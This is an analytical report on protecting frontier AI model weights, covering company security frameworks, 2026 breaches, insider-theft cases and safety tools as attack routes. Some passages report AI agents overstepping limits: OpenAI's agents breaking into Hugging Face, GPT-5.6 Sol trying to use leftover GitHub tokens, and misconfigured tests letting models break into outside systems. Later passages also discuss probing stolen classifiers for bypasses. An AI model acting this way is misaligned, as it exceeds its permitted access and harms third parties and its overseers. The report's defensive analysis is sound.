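Reviewers outside the companies mostly work from published documents. One review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the 2025 version better organised than its predecessor. But it criticised the sections on safeguards because they generally don't specify how confident the company must be that the safeguards work, and so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Another, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed level 2+ but called the new section on governance thin and noted that the company still relies on its own judgement. These are useful criticisms of the written policies, but they can't show whether an engineer at either company could copy the weights.

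OpenAI also cites its SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certification. The report is an outside auditor's opinion on whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of months, and ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. These audits can catch controls that exist only on paper, but they don't test whether a capable thief could get the weights. Okta held both credentials when an intruder entered its support system in 2023.

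Anthropic plans a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of how well they worked. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. An independent expert must examine the report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. That expert would see almost everything and could publish criticism of Anthropic's reasoning. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in the company.

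This is the strongest check any of the companies has promised, but the expert would be judging a report written by Anthropic rather than inspecting the machines that hold the weights. *AI Security Priorities* found that practical methods for auditing AI security are still missing, but some of the promises seem easy to test. An auditor could ask one administrator to try opening the weights alone, try to send a large harmless file out of the protected network, or look for copies missing from the register. The auditor could do all of this without seeing the weights, and could publish the results without telling a thief much.

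Occasionally, outsiders can see a promise disrupt a company's work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not only at release, once a model's dangerous abilities reach the level it calls Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out this level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It introduced stronger encryption and other protection for the weights of its more capable models, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new standard. Eleven days later, a significant number of tasks were still on hold, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

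OpenAI's reported pause is better evidence of commitment than a list of controls, because delays hurt a company that is racing its competitors. But the public has only OpenAI's word for what it paused and changed. The framework may not fully explain these decisions, because OpenAI was also reacting to an embarrassing incident in July.

### Break-ins and leaks in 2026

In that incident, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They also reached secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, which a human intruder in the same position could have used just as well. OpenAI has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing access, and separated its systems so that one compromised program can't by itself open a way to the internet. Security specialists had recommended all of these precautions for years before AI agents became a concern.

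Human attackers had already reached OpenAI twice that spring through free software. At the end of March, someone compromised Axios, a popular component that programs use to request data over the internet (unrelated to the news site). The attack affected a certificate and related material that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Anyone who stole the certificate could try to pass off a malicious program as ChatGPT. OpenAI traced the exposure to a build pipeline that relied on a movable tag and had no waiting period for new packages. Pipelines that ran Trivy had similar weaknesses.

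OpenAI then began adding waiting periods and other controls to its machines in stages, but it hadn't finished when the false TanStack packages appeared on 11 May. The company admitted in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that two employees' devices still lacked the new settings, which would have prevented the download. The malicious code took a limited number of credentials from repositories that the two employees could open. Those repositories also contained the certificates for OpenAI's apps on several platforms. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the credentials or reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

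OpenAI isolated the devices, replaced the credentials in all the affected repositories and hired an outside firm to help investigate. It also replaced the certificates, but gave Mac users until 12 June to update before it cancelled the old Mac certificate. Cancelling it at once might have stopped people from installing or opening genuine apps. In the meantime, OpenAI worked to block Apple's security approval for any new app signed with the old certificate, so that a Mac would refuse to open a fake app unless the user overrode the warning. This seems a sensible compromise, and it shows why companies hesitate to cancel credentials quickly even when they know which ones to cancel.

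The two attacks were about six weeks apart, which was long enough for OpenAI to protect two more laptops. But large companies normally phase in such changes because changing every machine at once could stop their programmers from working, so some devices have to come last. Keeping signing certificates in code repositories is harder to defend. OpenAI hasn't said whether the certificates were there in usable form, but a competent reviewer would probably have asked about them before either attack.

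Meta lost far more code. In October, *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that thieves had used stolen credentials to enter the company's GitHub repositories. The credentials belonged to an employee, and Meta had discovered the intrusion several weeks earlier, according to *Хакери викрали код Meta та дані 1500 людей через GitHub* (InternetUA, 2026). Meta said about 99% of the stolen material was business data, including code for some of its products. The rest was personal data, mostly about US employees, that staff had stored in the repositories by mistake and against company policy.

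Meta stressed that the thieves had not entered its internal systems. The 99% figure should reassure its employees, but the code would interest a rival or someone planning another attack. The repositories also contained secrets, which a thief might have been able to use to gain further access until Meta replaced them after the theft. Meta has started scanning its repositories for misplaced user data and has worked with GitHub on extra protection.

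Anthropic's best-known leaks of 2026 involved no intruder. In March, Fortune reported that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. Within days, Anthropic also accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, when a routine release included a file from which readers could reconstruct about half a million lines. Anthropic blamed human error for both leaks, neither of which included model weights.

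Weights are much less likely to leak through this kind of mistake. Someone would notice a file of several terabytes in a routine software release, and few employees are in a position to add one. But the leaks show how easily a company that thinks hard about spies can accidentally publish its own secret ideas and plans, which are small enough to go unnoticed in a release.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

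OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to five people cited in a November 2026 Reuters story, republished as AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They had taken these concerns to senior managers and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. The story followed OpenAI's discovery of a recording device in a meeting room, which did not surprise several former employees.

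The complaints were largely about how much information people could access. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could open it could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the messaging service Slack.

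OpenAI replied that it's one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main repository doesn't contain the weights. Its spokesperson added that the company's recent actions showed that its security programme was working.

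The employees and the company could both be right, since OpenAI might guard its weights well and still let far too many people read about how it trained them. The sources were anonymous, and people who have left a company tend to remember the warnings that came true. But OpenAI has since acted as if it had a serious problem. One person told Reuters that in August an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. That is a large reassignment for a company that thinks its security is already adequate. The complaints may not have been the reason, though, because OpenAI was also tightening its rules for Astra that month after the Hugging Face incident.

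Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. This is similar to Anderson and Moore's point about externalities, since a company suffers all the harm from a delay but only part of the harm from a theft. DePue probably overstates the problem, since OpenAI did slow down in August, though only because of an incident and an unusually dangerous model.

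### Whether anyone has stolen weights

Both well-known leaks of important model weights came from people who had received them legitimately. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Mistral had marked that copy, and forensic watermarks seem best suited to this kind of use. Better security on the companies' own machines would not have prevented either leak.

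Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. No company is known to have confirmed one since, and according to the companies' own accounts, none of the 2026 incidents involved weight theft.

Good protection may explain part of this, since weights are stored in fewer places than code and are slow to move. The attackers in the TanStack case reached two laptops and some repositories, well short of a model's weights. But they were collecting any credentials they could find, and there is no sign that they were looking for weights. Their failure to steal any is therefore little evidence of how well OpenAI's defenses would protect against an attacker who was looking for them.

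Criminals may also have had little reason to steal model weights. Running a leading model takes many expensive chips, and a gang can make money more easily from customer records. A gang that stole weights could still demand a ransom from the developer, and that threat would be very effective against a company whose entire business depends on one model.

A more worrying explanation is that someone has stolen weights and nobody has noticed or disclosed it. A company can keep a theft from the public for more than a year, as OpenAI did. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal discussion forum early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI had told its employees and board but not the public or the police, because no customer data was involved and it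 believed the intruder had no connection with a foreign government. The public learned of the theft only because people talked to the newspaper.

How much the silence tells us depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone puts the chance that a leading company has lost its weights to a thief at 20%. This figure is invented, and so are the ones below. Let *d* be the chance that such a theft would be public by now. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that there was a theft is:

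- *0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8]*

| Chance that a theft would be public by now | Chance that there was one, given that none is |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 18.4% |

The top row is probably the best guide to what criminals have taken. Thieves who want money have to tell somebody what they have, as Klue's attacker and the gang that published the European Commission's data did, and a copy of a famous model would attract a lot of attention. No such copy has appeared, which is good evidence that criminals haven't taken the weights of the leading closed models.

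For states, the bottom row seems closer. A government that ran a stolen model in private would have no reason to mention it, and RAND's experts noted that state attacks seldom become public. The lack of public reports since 2025 is therefore almost no evidence for or against a state theft.

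## Insider cases from court records and company disclosures

An employee who already has access to a model's weights doesn't have to break in to steal them. Public knowledge about such insiders comes from criminal cases, lawsuits and the few incidents that companies have chosen to describe. None of the AI cases below is known to involve weights, but they show what access the employees had and how they were caught. Cases from security agencies and vendors add evidence about insiders who run the security controls themselves.

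### Four kinds of insider

Insiders have different motives, and a precaution that stops one kind of insider may not stop another. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, stole trade secrets willingly. A grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The department alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal account while he had secret ties to AI companies in China. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, which require an intent to benefit a foreign government, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

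Ding took more than a thousand files over about a year, mostly about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models. Google discovered how much he had taken only after learning that he had presented himself at a Beijing conference as the head of his own company.

A recruited employee steals for someone else, in return for money or under pressure. US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with giving Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents and critics of the Saudi government, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. Prosecutors said Abouammo received a luxury watch and several hundred thousand dollars. A jury convicted him in August 2022, and the court scheduled a new sentencing hearing for June 2025, according to the department's *United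 States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before agents could arrest him, so he has not been tried.

In a smaller case in 2025, the security company CrowdStrike fired an employee who had shared pictures of his screen with outsiders, which a criminal group then posted online. The group claimed it had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network. CrowdStrike said that nobody had breached its systems and that it had passed the case to the police. It has not confirmed the payment, and the group has reason to exaggerate how close it came to getting access.

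Some insiders are hired under a false identity. In July 2024 KnowBe4, which trains companies' staff to recognise deception, hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity and an altered photograph. He had passed a background check and four video interviews. KnowBe4 sent him a laptop, which began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. The company's security team noticed and cut the laptop off within about half an hour. New employees had very limited access, and KnowBe4 reported no loss of data.

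KnowBe4 was one of many companies that hired North Korean workers. In 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies, partly by keeping their work laptops running in her home. Most of these workers seem to have been after salaries for their government more than secrets. But they have the same access as someone hired to steal secrets, and their government could ask them to do that too.

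Careless employees don't intend harm, so they aren't insiders in the strict sense. Examples include the contractor who published CISA's keys and the Samsung engineers who pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT in 2023 to get help with it. Background checks don't catch such people because there is nothing in their backgrounds to find. Blocking the mistakes works better and also prevents some deliberate theft.

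The legal outcomes differ widely, and news coverage often fails to distinguish them. A conviction means a jury or a guilty plea has settled the main facts, while a charge or a lawsuit gives one side's account.

| Person | Employer | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Joshua Schulte | CIA | Convicted by a jury, 2022 |
| Ahmad Abouammo | Twitter | Convicted by a jury, 2022 |
| Peter Williams | L3Harris Trenchant | Pleaded guilty, 2025 |
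| Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin | Incident-response firms | Pleaded guilty, 2025 |
| Linwei Ding | Google | Convicted by a jury, 2026 |
| Ali Alzabarah | Twitter | Charged, left the country |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | OpenAI | Charged in 2026, awaiting trial |
| Xuechen Li | xAI | Sued by his employer in 2025 |
| Unnamed employee | CrowdStrike | Fired, case passed to the police |
| Unnamed impostor | KnowBe4 | Removed, no public trial |

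### People who run the controls

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA and helped administer the servers that held them. In April 2016, after a dispute with a colleague, he gave himself back some access that his managers had removed. They noticed, warned him and took away his administrator rights. But he had already opened an administrator session on one server, and nobody closed it. He used that session to restore his rights, copy the whole archive of tools and delete hundreds of log files. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered offenses involving child abuse images.

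The managers followed much of the standard advice, spotting the misuse within days and acting on it. But like Cloudflare and CISA, they cancelled most of the access and missed some. This mistake is much more dangerous with a disgruntled administrator, because he knows exactly which access they missed.

The CIA's own review, which Senator Ron Wyden released in redacted form in 2020, harshly criticized the unit's routine precautions. Staff shared administrator passwords, most of the tools were not divided into separate compartments, and the agency had no effective control over removable drives. Nobody monitored what users did on the system, so the agency learned of the theft a year later, from WikiLeaks. The reviewers admitted that if a foreign state had taken the data without disclosing it, the CIA might still not have known.

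They also couldn't tell how much he had taken, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is 17 times the size of the 2-terabyte model used earlier to illustrate egress limits. A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from copying files to a drive and carrying it out of the building, so a company that relies on the size of its weights to make theft harder also has to control its USB ports.

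Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. Over about three years he copied at least eight components of these tools to a portable drive and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of trade-secret theft, and a judge later sentenced him to just over seven years. Prosecutors put the company's losses at $35 million.

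When Trenchant discovered a leak in 2024, it put Williams in charge of the investigation. He was the natural choice because he headed the division and had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. He continued selling after he took charge. During this period, Trenchant fired another employee, who told TechCrunch that the company had made him a scapegoat. A company can prevent a leaker from running the investigation by deciding in advance that someone outside the affected team will investigate any leak. This takes little effort, though an outsider will need longer to understand what happened.

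Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia, the firm that later helped Aqua investigate the Trivy attack, and Kevin Martin worked at DigitalMint, where he negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. In December 2025 both pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort companies with ransomware in 2023. One victim, a medical device maker, paid about $1.2 million. The case is weaker evidence of insider risk than the headlines suggested, because the two men are not known to have used their employers' access to reach these victims. They misused their knowledge of how companies respond to an attack. Prosecutors later accused another negotiator of telling a gang how much his own clients were prepared to pay, which is closer to an insider crime.

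Insiders who run security controls differ from other insiders mostly because they can interfere with the evidence. Ding could copy Google's files but couldn't erase Google's record of the copying, and investigators later used that record against him. Schulte deleted logs, and Williams supervised the people looking for him. Staff who run the controls also know which alarms exist, and their job includes opening sensitive systems at midnight.

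However, these were unusually powerful people in unusually trusting workplaces. CrowdStrike's employee worked at a security company too, and he is not known to have reached anything beyond what was on his own screen. Keeping logs where administrators can't edit them limits what they can hide and is much easier than judging their loyalty.

### Cases at AI companies

xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models to a personal system shortly before resigning, after selling about $7 million of company shares and accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI also said that he had admitted taking files. A judge soon barred him temporarily from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order is meant to prevent harm while a case goes on and doesn't decide who is right.

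xAI says its staff found the copying in a routine review of security logs more than two weeks after it happened, when Li had already left. Google and the CIA took longer to discover their insider thefts, but if the files had been model weights, xAI would still have found out too late to do anything except go to court.

FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, on 9 October 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found a hidden recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on about 30 September, two days after someone installed it. Alfozan faces one count under the federal Wiretap Act, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working for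 a foreign government.

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the FBI's affidavit. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, but cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. Staff had found the recorder five days earlier, so some later reports are wrong to say that this footage shows him planting it. OpenAI could not recover any files from the recorder's memory card.

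Prosecutors also rely on his questions to an AI tool OpenAI provides for its staff. He asked it which rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met external partners. He also used it to search for internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, according to a court filing described by AsiaOne.

An employee trying to book a meeting could ask almost any of these questions. An assistant that refused them all would be useless, and a person reviewing them one at a time would probably see nothing wrong. They look suspicious as a series, especially once someone has found a recorder. The tool made the search faster, but it also left a record, which a walk around the building would not have done. At a minimum, such a tool should answer only from documents the person asking is allowed to open. Calendars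 and travel plans may also need tighter permissions now that anyone can search them all in a minute.

The prosecution's account has grown since October. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports allegations that the employee uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. In a motion on 25 November, prosecutors said investigators had found dozens of recordings, including many of meetings he did not attend, along with AI-generated transcripts. They said many of the discussions may contain trade secrets, according to *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (Focal News, 2026). If the prosecutors are correct, OpenAI found one recorder within two days but had probably missed earlier recording.

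The defence disputes much of this, especially any suggestion of spying. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to fly home the day after his arrest. According to *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026), his lawyers answer that he had bought his family's one-way tickets himself more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend about two months of paternity leave there. He was also weeks away from an interview for US citizenship. The alleged Saudi contacts are what one would expect of a foreign agent, but also of a well-paid engineer whose home country is spending heavily on AI and wants him back.

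Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first kept the Saudi former OpenAI engineer in jail, troubled that the Saudi consulate had offered to cover his bail whatever the amount. On 24 November the judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). They then asked a court to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was due on 3 December.

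Both rulings concern whether he would flee, so neither is a verdict on the charge. The judge's remark describes the evidence he had seen by late November. It's a good reason not to call the case espionage, but more evidence could still emerge.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). A microphone could record executives discussing a new training method, but not model weights.

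### How the companies have responded

Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times investigation into how AI companies guard against state espionage. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and what the newspaper calls "tented spaces". It separates private meeting rooms from those open to visitors and sets different entry rules for each. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and says it vets employees strictly. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

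Some of this was in place before the recorder. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, who spent almost 24 years at the FBI, arrived in August 2025. The executive conference room was already off limits to engineers like Alfozan, but if the charges are true, that rule did not keep him out. Turnstiles would be more effective and would also record who went through.

Anthropic disclosed in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made before its shares began trading in November 2026, that it has been, and expects to remain, a target of people seeking jobs under false identities. It also warned that states or competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Companies list even remote risks in these filings because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning about pressure is weak evidence. The statement that impostors have already applied is stronger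 evidence because it is a claim of fact, with legal consequences if false, but it doesn't show whether any were hired.

Anthropic has also specified which insiders its protections should stop. In May 2025, just before introducing stronger security measures, it revised its standard to leave out employees with access to the systems that process the weights. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of quietly dropping a commitment to strong insider protections with this change. "Quietly" is arguable, since Anthropic published the new text, but the employees it left out are those who could most easily steal the weights, and Schulte would have been one of them. Anthropic may have been honest about what it could achieve. If so, other companies that promise to stop insiders should explain whether that includes administrators.

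### What the precautions cost

Tighter access controls slow research. AI researchers get ideas from colleagues on other projects, and a closed building makes that harder. Approvals also take time. If staff make 60 requests a day to use the weights directly and each takes a colleague ten minutes to check, checking takes ten working hours a day, and the researchers lose more time waiting. A rival with looser rules avoids these delays. The same pressure existed inside the CIA, where the review found that Schulte's unit had put building new tools ahead of securing its own systems.

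Suspicion based on nationality is worse, because it harms people who have done nothing wrong. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. Several prosecutions of academics collapsed, including that of Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, and the department ended the programme after concluding that it had created a perception of bias. American AI companies depend heavily on researchers born abroad, many of them in China. If those researchers feel unwelcome, they can take their knowledge elsewhere, which no security measure can prevent.

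Nationality is also a poor guide to individuals. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom would steal. A thousand employees, including three of the thieves, come from a country that worries the security team. Although the rate of thieves in that group is six times the rate among everyone else, 997 of the thousand are innocent, and a team that watches only them misses two of the five thieves. The real cases support this, since Schulte, Goldberg and Martin were Americans, and Williams came from one of America's closest allies.

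Monitoring everybody avoids this unfairness but produces many false alarms. In the same invented company, a system that flags four of the five thieves and 1% of honest staff will flag about 54 people, 50 of them innocent. The security team has to decide how to treat them before it knows which four are thieves, so a short, polite check might be acceptable, but suspending them all would not be.

Investigators can also be used against critics, or appear to be. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had upset the company by sending the board a memo that called its protection against foreign spies weak, and that a member of the human resources staff had called his concern about Chinese espionage racist. OpenAI denied that it fired him for raising security concerns. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but employees at other companies will have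 noticed the dispute. A company needs its staff to report weaknesses, and they are less likely to do so if the team that receives the report might first examine their messages.

That team also has privileged access. It needs to read activity logs, private messages and file-access records to find a thief, and it learns what the company doesn't monitor. An attacker who recruited one of its members, or stole a member's password, would know which employees have debts or grievances and could choose whom to approach. Intelligence experience brings skill but doesn't guarantee loyalty. Schulte had a top-secret clearance, and Williams had worked for an intelligence agency.

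The company can manage the risk if it treats the team like other administrators. A second person, perhaps in the legal department, could approve each search of an employee's messages, and someone outside the team could receive the record of searches. The team also shouldn't have access to the weights, since it rarely needs it.

### Rules that apply to everyone

Two-person approval is one precaution that doesn't require anyone to judge a colleague's loyalty. Nobody, from a new contractor to the chief executive, can copy or move the weights alone. Because the rule applies to everyone, it doesn't single out a nationality, and an employee being blackmailed can truthfully say he can't do what the blackmailer wants. It also helps against stolen passwords, because a thief would need two people's passwords.

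If one employee in a thousand would help steal the weights and the company assigns the second person at random, a thief has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a willing partner. His chance is higher if he can choose the partner, so the company should not let employees choose.

Honest colleagues are a more likely weakness than dishonest ones. According to the indictment, Ding got another Google employee to scan his badge at the office while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at work. The colleague may have thought it a harmless favour. An approver who trusts the person asking, or who has too many requests to read carefully, can also unknowingly help a thief get access to the weights. If the approver grants one in ten bad requests without reading them, a thief who can try ten times has a 65% chance of success. The remedy is to keep requests few and to investigate a strange one the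 first time somebody refuses it, so that the thief doesn't get ten tries.

Two-person approval also fails if one administrator can switch it off, as Schulte's ability to restore his own rights suggests. Changes to the approval system should therefore also require two people. Even then, the system protects only what a computer can lock, so it would not have kept a recorder out of a meeting room or stopped Ding from using what he knew about Google's chips.

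Other rules that apply to everyone are less burdensome. A company can block removable drives on every machine near the weights, end access automatically when a task is finished, and require every new employee to collect a laptop in person with an identity document. In-person collection would probably have stopped KnowBe4's impostor, though it would require some travel from honest remote employees. Together with two-person approval, these rules would have obstructed most of the thefts described here. The company would still need some monitoring, because approved users can misuse their access, but it could focus on a few systems and not monitor most employees' messages.

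### The insiders nobody caught

Court records include only the insiders who were caught, and several of these were easy to catch because their actions had public results. Ding appeared on stage as a chief executive, and Schulte's files appeared on WikiLeaks. An engineer who copied a set of weights, gave them to one government and stayed in his job would do nothing so visible.

Companies also don't disclose many cases. CrowdStrike had already fired its employee when the gang posted his pictures, and without them the public might never have heard of him. A firm that quietly dismisses a suspect avoids bad publicity and a long trial in which its lawyers may have to describe the secrets he took. The published cases therefore can't be used to estimate the rate of insider theft, and collecting more of them wouldn't help unless companies also reported the ones that never reach a court.

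The same problem affects any conclusion about who steals. If investigators scrutinize employees with ties to one country twice as much, they will find about twice as many thieves among them even if the true rates are equal. The prosecutions would then seem to justify the extra scrutiny. Checking a random sample of access logs from all employees would give a fairer comparison, and a company could do that without waiting for a crime.

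## Safety tools at AI companies as a way in

An intruder who takes over an AI company's safety tool gets that tool's access without having to recruit an employee. In 2026 attackers broke into several such tools, or into companies that supply or use them. They stole keys and stored conversations and used models without paying, but there is no public sign that they reached the weights of a leading closed model.

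Most safety tools don't need the weights, because they only send a model questions or read its answers. Interpretability software is the main exception. In the table's last column, "incident" means someone has broken into a tool of that kind, its supplier or its user, and "analogy" means the concern rests on what has happened to security vendors and agencies.

| Tool | Can read | Can change or run | Needs the weights? | What a thief would gain | Basis |
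|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation software and test environments | Test questions, answers, keys to the models | Code that models write | Rarely | Keys, unpublished results, use of the models | Incident |
| Stores of logged conversations | Prompts and answers, with any secrets in them | Its own records | No | Private data, credentials, answers to train a rival model on | Incident |
| Input and output classifiers | Every request or answer they check | Whether a request goes through | Usually only their own | Live conversations, a way to study the filter | Incident at a supplier |
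| Collections of dangerous test prompts | Harmful questions, sometimes with answers | Nothing | No | Prompts that get past safeguards, dangerous information | Analogy |
| Interpretability software | The model's internal calculations | Those calculations, while the model runs | Yes | The weights | Analogy |
| Gateways | Keys to many models, all traffic | Requests to any connected model, sometimes custom code | No | All the keys, often a way into the company's cloud | Incident |
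| Outside evaluators' access | Answers from unreleased models, confidential documents | Large numbers of tests | Rarely | Much of what the evaluator can see | Incident |

### Keys inside the test software

A program that tests a model has to send it questions, so it holds an API key, the credential that lets a program use a model over the internet. It often holds a second key for another model that grades the answers. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an intruder stole 29 such keys in October 2026 from Comet, the company behind the evaluation platform Opik. The keys were Comet's own, for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The intruder got in with a key from an inactive account that still had access to some of Comet's internal test workspaces, then exploited a flaw in Opik.

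The account had no administrator rights, so a review that looked only at administrators would have missed it. Comet learned of the theft from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. Comet then revoked the keys, fixed the flaw and checked every workspace for other members who no longer needed access. It says the intruder did not reach customer data or customers' keys.

Test environments can also contain credentials left there by accident. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI acknowledged its models had gone beyond the limits of tests run by Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In one case GPT-5.6 Sol tried to recover accounts with GitHub tokens that another AI agent had left behind. A human intruder could have used the same tokens. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that misconfigured tests had connected its models to the real internet, where they broke into outside systems.

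Shared evaluation software creates a further risk. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations, and describes a worldwide community of model developers, academics and government institutes that work on them. If an attacker altered a release of a program like Inspect, many of its users would install it, as Trivy's users did. This is an analogy and doesn't describe any attack on Inspect.

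### Conversations, filters and dangerous prompts

Companies keep conversations so that they can investigate misuse and find where their safeguards failed. These records can contain more than the company intended to collect. Together AI, which runs other developers' models for its customers, exposed some of its records in 2026 when an AI coding agent published a credential in a public repository. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, an outsider downloaded samples of requests from June and July and then tested secrets found in them. The thieves who took support messages through Salesloft's chat tool had also searched those messages for secrets.

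Software can put secrets in logs too. LiteLLM reported that in March 2026 its gateway had a fault that could copy users' API keys into logs when certain custom safety filters ran. Anyone allowed to read these logs, which were kept for oversight, could then read the keys, even if they had no need for them.

A classifier has to read each request or answer it checks. An intruder who controlled one could watch conversations as they happened or let harmful requests through. Stealing a copy might be more useful, because the thief could test harmful requests on it in private until one got past. Some classifiers read the main model's internal signals instead of its text, which saves computing power but requires running them close to the weights.

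The only known break-in involving AI companies' safety tools was at a supplier. A LiteLLM notice about the May 2026 attack that spread through TanStack cites a news report that names Guardrails AI, which makes filtering software, among the victims. But the attackers altered more than 170 packages across the campaign, so they were probably not targeting filtering software in particular.

A collection of dangerous prompts is most like the archive of hacking tools that Joshua Schulte took from the CIA. Both hold in one place what an organisation has learned about successful attacks. The valuable parts of a prompt collection are the wording that got past a model's safeguards and any correct answers that testers keep for marking. The questions about weapons are worth little by themselves, since anyone can write them. After a leak, a company can train its models to refuse the prompts, but it can't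 retract the answers. These collections are also small enough for an attacker to copy out under almost any egress limit.

Interpretability software poses the greatest danger to weights because it needs them to work. Researchers also change it often and build it partly from free components. If one component were malicious and the software ran where it could open the weight files, the attacker would have the same access to the weights as the researcher. This argument, too, is based on Trivy and similar cases.

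### The gateway and the forgotten key

A gateway sends a company's requests to many models and keeps the keys for all of them. This makes it a convenient place to set spending limits, filter harmful requests and keep logs. LiteLLM, one of the most popular gateways, is present in about a third of cloud environments, according to *Off Guard*, a study for Wiz (Cohen and Shriki, 2026).

Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. Of these, 9.6%, or about 295, accepted a default master key or required no key. Cohen and Shriki also found that a feature for adding custom filters could give an administrator full control of the machine running the gateway. On those gateways, any stranger could have become an administrator and used a tool meant for restricting models to get into the company's cloud. LiteLLM has fixed this flaw. It has also fixed a second one that attackers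 were already exploiting, in the part of the gateway that connects models to outside tools.

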